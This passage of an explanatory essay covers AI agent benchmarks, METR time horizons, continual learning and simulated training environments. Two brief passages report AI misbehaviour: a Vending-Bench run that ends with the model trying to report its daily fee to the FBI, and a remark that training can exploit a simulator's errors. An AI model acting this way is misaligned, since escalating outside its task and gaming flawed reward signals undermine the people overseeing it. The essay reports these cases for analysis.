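This is contamination, a particular danger when both the test and the training corpus are fixed, because anything on the internet can end up in the next training set. A year of Spanish lessons can't leak in the same way, since the pupil's answers depend on what the tutor does. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and is investing in tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Private tests deal with leaks, but a secret ten-minute problem still tests only ten minutes of work.

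Faulty tests lower SWE-bench Verified scores and contamination raises them, so nobody can correct a score just by adding or subtracting a few points. The tests can also be too lenient. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score has no room left once a model reaches 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

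1. Skilled people attempt each task, with instructions and tools much like the agent's. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check for cheating.
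4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 0.5.

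GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If β is 0.6, an illustrative value, the curve predicts:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 28 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

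*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) put the best horizon at around 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives about 110 minutes for o3 and reports that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6-month figure even though the tasks changed.

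A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for three days, because the people who set the times were skilled but new to the project. Somebody who knew the code might have needed far less time.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain a lot of separate work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The time horizon therefore tests some of the memory and recovery that short items leave out.

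### How far to trust it

*How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the earliest version, most of them cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a developer could raise its score by training on such contests. In January 2026 METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and those lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Models soon caught up with the larger collection, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Small analytical choices had also begun to matter more. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimated horizons of some recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

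The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR's averages ignore people who tried a task and failed. Those people would presumably have needed longer than the ones who succeeded, so leaving them out makes tasks look too short. Including them raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so ten hours could become about four hours or 23. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

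A constant doubling time doesn't mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that for tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the time barely predicts how hard the task is for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks are harder in the way METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that measures of AI lack the equal-sized units that temperature has in degrees Celsius, so a curve that bends upwards may only reflect the choice of scale.

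The most serious worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. The November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on these hard-to-score tasks, but METR can't give a figure like 27 hours for such tasks.

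Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between tidy tasks and real work. He extrapolates METR's results to estimate that the best models of September 2026 would succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. That length is 133 times the figure he takes from OpenAI's own data on its researchers' use of agents and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and nine minutes. When he matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

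An 80% threshold exaggerates the difference if some real requests are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could do a fifth of what researchers ask for, an agent that did everything else perfectly would succeed 80% of the time, and one more kind of failure would reduce its 80% horizon to almost nothing. Impossible requests affect a 50% threshold less. By Huxiu's account, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks by October. Their 50% horizon on real research was therefore probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But their success rate had doubled since March, so performance on real work was also rising fast.

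METR has proposed a measure for work that doesn't end in a pass or a fail. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which hiring people would achieve as much as running the agent. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR spent heavily on running each of six agents and measured expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but as spending rose, they achieved less than people would have for the same money. Stronger models have replaced all four, but the pattern matters because a test that stopped after the first $1,000 would have made the later two look better than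 people.

### Paid projects and a simulated shop

"Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

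The best agent in that first test, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files, missing parts or videos that stopped early. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months but is still below half. The index is also easier than real work in one respect, because real clients usually change their minds during a project and the index has no client.

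Vending-Bench, introduced by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each decision is easy, but there are thousands of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run it sold nothing. One run ended with the model trying to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a lack of memory space was probably not the cause.

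A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and scores the final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both models were consistent enough to stay in business for the year, which earlier 2025 models often weren't, but they finished far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make. Several generations of better models have appeared since.

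The leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, but only with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Its weights were the same with or without the harness, so most of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already worked out, and the score partly measures the software around the model.

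### Did the short scores mislead?

In 2025, high scores on short benchmarks were a poor guide to how well models could do paid work. Huang and colleagues note that models could score over 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. At about the same time, the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The time horizon was a poor guide too. The GPT-5 curve above predicts about a 20% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task, the length of the median freelance project, but GPT-5's actual score on the index was less than a tenth of that.

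A year later, with a 27-hour horizon and the same slope, the curve predicts about 68% on an 11.5-hour task, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the freelance projects. The gap between predicted and actual scores has shrunk from more than tenfold to less than twofold. This calculation is very rough, because METR mostly tests software work and the freelance projects involve a lot of design. Still, there would have been no reason to expect the gap to shrink if the skills METR measures were irrelevant to freelance work.

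So the scores poorly measured what models could do at the time, but they were a fairly good sign of what models would soon be able to do. One reason is that, by the half-life arithmetic, a small gain in reliability per step can multiply the length of task an agent completes.

The forecast's success does not show that high scores on short benchmarks lead automatically to long-task ability. It worked partly because developers treated low scores on long tasks as a problem to fix. They spent that year training agents on longer tasks and building harnesses to manage the agents' memory, and a company that had trained its models only on exam questions might have seen much less improvement. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons grew two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones, although the two groups also differed in how much computation they used per answer.

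This record counts against the view that systems built on human data can only do well on short tasks. It counts less against Silver and Sutton, who called for a stream of experience, because every one of these long tests erases the agent's experience when it ends.

### What a reset erases

When METR gives an agent six attempts at a task, the agent starts the sixth with no memory of the first five. This keeps the attempts statistically independent. But a person who had debugged the same system five times would be very quick the sixth time, and this is much of what employers mean by experience. The Remote Labor Index also starts every project with an agent that has no memory of earlier projects. Even Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year, starts each run on day one with $500 and an agent that doesn't remember which suppliers cheated it in earlier runs.

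A reset also removes the later consequences of an agent's actions. An agent that writes messy but working code passes the test and never has to maintain that code. A Spanish tutor could get its pupil good marks in June by drilling past papers. This would count as a success on a one-year test even if the pupil hated Spanish by then and never spoke it again.

Testers could measure learning between tasks without waiting for years. They could give an agent 20 jobs in a row from the same client, let it keep what it learns, and also give the last five jobs to a fresh copy. The two scores on those five jobs would be far apart for the agent that improved from 10% to 90%, but the same for the one that succeeded half the time throughout, however high its score on any single job.

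## Must a general agent keep learning after it is deployed?

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it. A model that teaches a pupil Spanish therefore has the same weights in the two-hundredth lesson as in the first, and it can improve only through what the surrounding software has saved. Sutton thinks this rules out real expertise. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he dismissed claims that a system that "doesn't learn at all anymore" has PhD-level ability.

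### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's reason is the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in a 2024 paper. The argument goes like this:

1. The world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. An agent therefore can't store the best action for every situation, and has to rely on approximations.
3. With limited capacity, no approximation is good everywhere.
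4. At any one time, the agent deals with only a small part of the world.
5. So it does better if it keeps adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

Suppose a tutor can store only one setting, the number of new words in a lesson. One pupil learns best with 10 and another with 30. The best fixed setting is 20, which is wrong by 10 for both. A tutor that adjusts the setting for each pupil, which researchers call tracking, can get close to 10 and then close to 30 without storing both numbers at once.

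This is a good argument for changing behaviour, but it doesn't show where the change has to be stored. The tutor could keep its weights frozen and write the two numbers in a file. A computer's processor stays the same while it runs programs written after it was made, and a fixed network with enough rewritable memory could in principle be just as flexible.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the agent as a program running inside its own environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They show that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal on a measure they call interactivity, which is higher when behaviour grows more complex but stays predictable from past experience. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much lower an agent's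 prediction errors are if it continues learning than if it stops. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero by definition, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Their agent also has an "internal state" that it keeps updating. They suggest thinking of this as a network's weights, but a file of notes would also fit the definition.

Javed makes a more practical case for changing weights. He told Sequoia Capital that context can change what a model does, but only because the model has already learned how to respond to that kind of context. He compared this with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something their brains had relied on for decades. Sutton added that training a language model creates an enormous number of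 new concepts, and that he wants this to happen more than once.

Sutton's joint essay with Silver, which accepted in-context learning, was less strict.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Neural networks cope badly with training that continues after release, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old skills. Suppose a tiny network answers an old question by adding two weights, both equal to 1, and correctly gets 2. A new question uses only the first weight, and its answer should be 3. Training raises that weight to 3, so the network now answers the old question with 4. The same thing can happen across billions of weights when a model trains on one user's corrections.

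The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. This can happen even if the network remembers everything it already knew. The remedies for the two problems also conflict, since very small changes to the weights protect old skills but make new ones slow to learn.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They took 1,000 kinds of image from the ImageNet collection and paired them to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They trained one network on the tasks in turn, using 1,200 images for each task and testing it on 200 others. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a linear network, about the simplest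 kind, and with some settings it did worse.

They also taught a larger network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time while it kept practising the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first, but reduced accuracy after about 40 kinds. By the end, the network that had learned continually was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

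The most worrying result came from a simulated ant learning to walk by RL. Its performance got steadily worse when the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. It also collapsed when the friction stayed constant: the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then declined, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. An RL agent's data changes whenever its behaviour does, so its performance can collapse even in a stable environment.

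Many units (artificial neurons) in the failing networks had become almost inactive, and others had become too similar to one another. The weights also tended to grow.

### How continual backpropagation works

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each weight should change. It starts with random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on, but training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding more:

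1. The network makes a prediction and updates its weights in the usual way.
2. The algorithm updates a utility score for every unit, which estimates how much other units rely on it.
3. It finds the units that are old enough to replace and adds a tiny fraction of their number to a running count.
4. When the count passes one, it replaces the eligible unit with the lowest utility. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
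5. It protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of updates.

The formula for utility is

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σₖ |wₖ|

where h is the unit's output and the wₖ are its outgoing weights. If a unit's outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.3 and its output is 1.5, its current contribution is 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If its output is only 0.02, the contribution is 0.016, and the unit will soon be a candidate for replacement.

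A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it can't disturb what the network already does. This also gives it a utility of zero, so without protection the algorithm would immediately replace it again. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the algorithm protected each new unit for 1,000 updates. The last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

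Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and with a slight penalty on large weights it kept the ant walking. On the paired images, a penalty on large weights with no added randomness also worked for at least 5,000 tasks, so the results don't quite support the abstract's claim that only methods which keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. On the ant, though, the penalty alone made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

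*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the utility score rests on heuristics. One weakness is that the score discounts past contributions quickly. With a decay rate of 0.99, a contribution loses half its influence after about 69 updates. A unit that a Spanish tutor needs only for the subjunctive could therefore score low after a few weeks of lessons on food. This makes the method better at addressing loss of plasticity than forgetting. To address forgetting, Sutton also wants each weight to learn at its own rate, as in OaK.

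### Do language models lose plasticity?

Dohare and colleagues didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs that cost millions of dollars each. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since looked for the problem in small ones, with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

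Training on other languages at first made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The effects were small, a few per cent or less for the larger models. Three models trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages showed the same pattern.

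The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times as large can train for only about 6.7 times as long before it begins to lose plasticity. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters, which fits an earlier finding by Jacob Springer and colleagues that models of about that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion.

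For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula puts the point of decline at about 540 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, so it could be badly wrong. But if it is roughly right, a frontier model trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens may be near that point when developers release it. A single user would add little to that total. At perhaps 12,000 tokens each, 200 hour-long Spanish lessons come to 2.4 million tokens, far too few to cause the decline in a large model. For a personal tutor, forgetting is probably the more urgent problem, unless the tutor learns by RL and deteriorates as quickly as the ant did.

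Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but didn't test it, so the main evidence for it still comes from image classifiers and a simulated ant. It works by replacing inactive units, and one of their findings suggests that might not be enough. The model with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, yet its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, so something else may also be causing the loss.

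Other ways of resetting networks have had some success with language models. *FIRE* (2026) reports that partly reinitialising a model before further pretraining reduced the damage from loss of plasticity. Starting again from random weights didn't help, because the loss of useful knowledge outweighed the gain in flexibility.

In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past examples and let a transformer read them while it worked on each new one. Loss of plasticity disappeared in several small tasks, without any change to backpropagation. They suspect that in-context learning was responsible. If so, an agent that can reread its experience may have less need for weights that stay adaptable.

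### What developers use instead

Long contexts are the simplest substitute for changing the weights. The software puts the whole history of a job into the model's input, and the model uses the parts that matter. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing about 30-fold a year, and that models are getting much better at using them. A context of 1 million tokens holds about 80 Spanish lessons, so even threefold growth over the next year, a tenth of that rate, would make room for the full 200. But very long contexts are slow and expensive without further progress in hardware and algorithms.

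Written memory takes less space. The agent writes notes on what it has learned, such as "Ana confuses por and para", and reads them at the next lesson. When there are too many notes to read, a retrieval system searches for the relevant ones. The search can miss useful notes if the agent doesn't know what to look for. For example, a search for notes on the subjunctive may miss the one that says Ana stops talking when anyone interrupts her. Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers on agent memory published between 2023 and 2025, and found that researchers increasingly use RL to teach agents what to keep, summarise and discard.

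Some developers do change the weights, but in batches. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor collects data from many users and then updates its autocomplete model. He counts this as continual learning, though he considers it very inefficient. Averaging over many users limits the damage from a single odd example, but a user who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with perhaps 100,000 others. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* uses a stricter definition. A company could retrain its coding agent every month on the agent's successes and end up with a very powerful agent, but by this definition the agent still wouldn't be learning continually.

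Text takes less storage than personal weights and is easier to correct. A separate copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up about a terabyte per user even at one byte per parameter, compared with about 10 megabytes for a year of lesson transcripts. Giving each user a smaller set of added weights instead of a full copy would narrow the difference. Ana can also read a note about herself and delete it if it is wrong, which she can't do with a change to billions of weights.

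### Patel and Lambert on learning on the job

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent many hours trying to get language models to rewrite transcripts, choose clips and draft essays with him for his podcast. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. A human editor who started at that level would get better with feedback, but Patel could only keep changing the prompt.

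Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. He granted that a model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He doubted that a written summary could preserve them outside fields like software, where most of what matters is already text.

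Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that language models already pick up subtle context extremely fast, but people haven't given them enough of it. He didn't know anyone who had digitised all the context relevant to their job. Everything he had published in his newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context window, but he had never tried giving it to one. He expected bigger contexts, better memory features and stronger models to make the results "appear magical" within about 18 months.

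Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. By December 2025, Patel expected the laboratories to release something called continual learning in 2026 and improve it gradually, as they had done with in-context learning since GPT-3. He thought it might take another five to ten years to match people.

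GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 partly support both Patel and Lambert. The model did much worse with only its own notes than with its earlier reasoning preserved, so Patel was right that a summary can lose a lot. But the lost information was still text, and the model performed almost perfectly when it had that text, as Lambert would have predicted. These games take far less time than learning a job, however, and don't require a physical skill like playing the saxophone.

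There is also disagreement about what context can do in principle. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* disagrees, arguing that a model can only infer explanations from the range it can already consider, and that the right one may lie far outside that range however long the context is. A doctor who had never heard of bacteria wouldn't discover them by rereading patients' notes. Success at unfamiliar games shows that a model can consider more than the individual rules it saw in training, but not that it can consider enough to develop a new science.

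### EdgeBench and learning within one project

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measures how much agents improve during a long task. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts put an average of 57.2 hours into each. Agents get at least 12 hours. They can run their own checks as often as they like and submit work to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments based on tests the agents can't see.

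The researchers ran five models three times on each task, and collected about 38,000 hours of work in all. Progress on single tasks was erratic, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, it closely followed a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is time, S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 1 come close to the published averages:

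| Hours | Published score | Score from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

On this curve, another 60 hours would add about three points. The agent improves quickly at first and then levels off, unlike a person who is still getting better at a job after a year. The exact formula matters less than the paper's title suggests, since three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well.

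The score records an agent's best result so far, so it can't fall, and it would tend to rise even if the agent were just guessing repeatedly. To check for this, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks and compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent was using its experience. In another test, on 42 tasks, an agent with a context of 1 million tokens beat one with 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, although both could save files.

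In one example of this learning, an agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from the detectors' data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. It made its biggest gain after the judge's comments showed that its estimates of the source's motion were the weakest part and it spent an hour concentrating on them. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

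Newer models also learn faster. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models began with similar scores, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, and overall the gain doubled roughly every three months. Much of the improvement in learning on the job has therefore come from better frozen models, as Lambert expected.

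### Fixing a failure without learning the lesson

*EdgeBench* tests whether experience helps an agent with the same task. A good employee also has to apply that experience to the next task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using ten models whose weights stayed fixed. Three existing systems let the agents save what they learned as a collection of memories, a document of skills, or guidance built into the harness. The tasks involved household chores in a text simulation, customer service, websites and online shopping.

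The researchers deliberately made the conditions harsh. Each model worked through tasks it had already failed three times. It could learn only from its failures, and nobody told it whether an attempt had succeeded or what the right answer was. The researchers then let it retry the failed tasks and gave it new ones.

Agents solved some failed tasks when they tried again, but rarely improved for long on new ones. On four websites, they solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had failed. Some of that may be luck, since a model that can solve a task one time in ten will fail it four times in a row about 66% of the time. On new tasks, one small model's success rate on a Reddit-like site fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, but there were only 27 tasks, so this was a drop from seven successes to two. In the shopping test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 31.1 to 23.8, while a smaller model with a different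 memory system rose from 21.6 to 32.2. A longer run of 800 household tasks brought no lasting improvement.

Many of the saved lessons were wrong. In one task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept looking for the lamp until it ran out of steps. It then saved its exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Human reviewers found that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's lessons from the household tasks misidentified the cause of the failure.

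Removing the bad lessons didn't solve the problem. The researchers kept only the lessons that people had checked and tested them in five combinations of model, memory system and environment. In all five, the agents got somewhat better at the original tasks, but in four they did no better on new tasks than agents with no saved experience. The lessons were true but too closely tied to the situations they came from.

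Agents that could learn from their successes improved much more on new tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when official feedback accompanied the failures. A success shows a whole sequence of actions that works, whereas a failure may only rule out one sequence among thousands. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a harder situation than most deployed agents face, since those agents succeed at least some of the time and users complain when they fail. The results are a reason for caution about agents that teach themselves in unfamiliar places, but much weaker evidence against written memory in general.

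### How much of the gap has closed

Frozen weights no longer seriously hinder learning within a single project that lasts hours or days. *EdgeBench* shows real gains from experience in work with frequent feedback, and the growing time horizons METR has measured would be hard to explain if agents couldn't use what they learned earlier in a task. Patel's complaint that models are stuck with the abilities they have on arrival was fair in mid-2025, but it is too strong for the best agents of late 2026.

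Agents have improved less clearly at learning across projects. Written notes preserve facts well, such as a client's preferred format or the grammar a pupil has already covered. They preserve skill less well, because the agent has to work out why something succeeded and state it at the right level of generality. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents often failed to do this. Updating the agent's weights might preserve skill better, but there is little evidence that it would at this scale, and the methods that prevent forgetting and loss of plasticity haven't been shown to work on large models.

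A fair test would give two copies of the same strong model the same year of work. One would keep notes and the other would update its weights. In the Spanish example, the first copy's notes could soon contain every word a pupil had said in 200 lessons, and would probably give it a very good picture of that pupil. Testing both copies with a new pupil who made different mistakes would reveal more, because they would have to apply what they had learned from a year of teaching.

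## Can built and simulated environments stand in for the world?

An agent can't learn from a year of work unless somebody gives it that work to do. Developers can build an environment by hand, as a game studio would. They can also train a model on recordings of the world and use its predictions as a simulator, or let the agent practise in the real world. A Spanish tutor, for example, could practise on scripted pupils who make mistakes from a list, on a language model playing a pupil, or on a real pupil such as Ana.

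Real practice is the most accurate option but the least convenient. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists its drawbacks: it is slow and expensive, mistakes can be permanent, it shows only the result of the action the agent took, and nobody can run thousands of copies of it.

### The small-world objection

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake". The program that generates the data is tiny compared with the world, so it leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. Javed added that somebody has to decide what the program contains. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that developers could just check which data lowered the loss, Javed asked who would produce the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday.

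Javed's example was a drone that finds its way by echo, like a bat. It could learn from echoes it collected while flying. But to simulate those echoes, you would first need experts who understood them, and he said that even data covering "50 different universes" wouldn't replace the experts.

*Saranga* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a palm-sized drone that detects obstacles with two ultrasound sensors. Propeller noise drowns out the echoes, so the researchers trained a neural network to recover them, using synthetic data and a limited amount of recorded noise. The drone flew each indoor course at least 20 times. It avoided every obstacle on 100% of flights in near-darkness, 90% in dense fog, 77% among transparent sheets and about 70% among a mixture of obstacles. Synthetic data can therefore teach a skill that works in the physical world. But the drone also supports Javed's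 point, because specialists worked out the acoustics, built a shield against the noise and decided what to simulate.

Huang's other counterexample was self-driving cars, since several newer companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed replied that engineers build those simulators and repeatedly find and fix their differences from reality. He would rather the agent did this itself.

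"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" (2025), by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, is stronger evidence for Huang's side. Their simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres, without recordings of human drivers. The system beat earlier ones on three driving benchmarks, but these were also simulations, and people had designed the roads and the reward.

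Javed's objection is mainly about labour, which may get cheaper, but Sutton's objection about accuracy matters more as tasks get longer. A simulator's errors can compound just as an imitator's do, so in the worst case the error in its estimate of the total reward grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 point and has a 0.1% chance of sending the agent somewhere it wouldn't really have gone. The estimate could then be wrong by about 5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task, but about 500 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task. In practice, many errors are harmless or cancel out.

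Training can also favor strategies that exploit a simulator's harmful errors. Google's *Closing the Simulation-to-Reality Gap for Deep Robotic Learning* (2017) warned that more powerful learning algorithms are more likely to find ways to cheat a simulator. Suppose 1,000 strategies are each really worth 50 points, and a simulator's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 66 points. With a million such strategies, it will be about 74.

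Real experiments can correct some of a simulator's error. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues) divides this error into a part that randomised experiments can identify and a part that no further interaction can reduce. But an inaccurate simulator can still be useful. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) recommends preparing as much as possible in simulation, because discovering basic mistakes through slow trials on a real system is tedious.

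### What XLand and AdA learned without human text

DeepMind has tested how general an agent can become by training only in built environments. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees a first-person view of the world as pixels, and each episode lasts two minutes.

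Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a beginner anything. The program therefore tried each task ten times and kept it only if the agent did better than random actions would but hadn't yet mastered it. As the agent improved, the tasks became harder. In one comparison, removing this filter reduced performance by about 65%.

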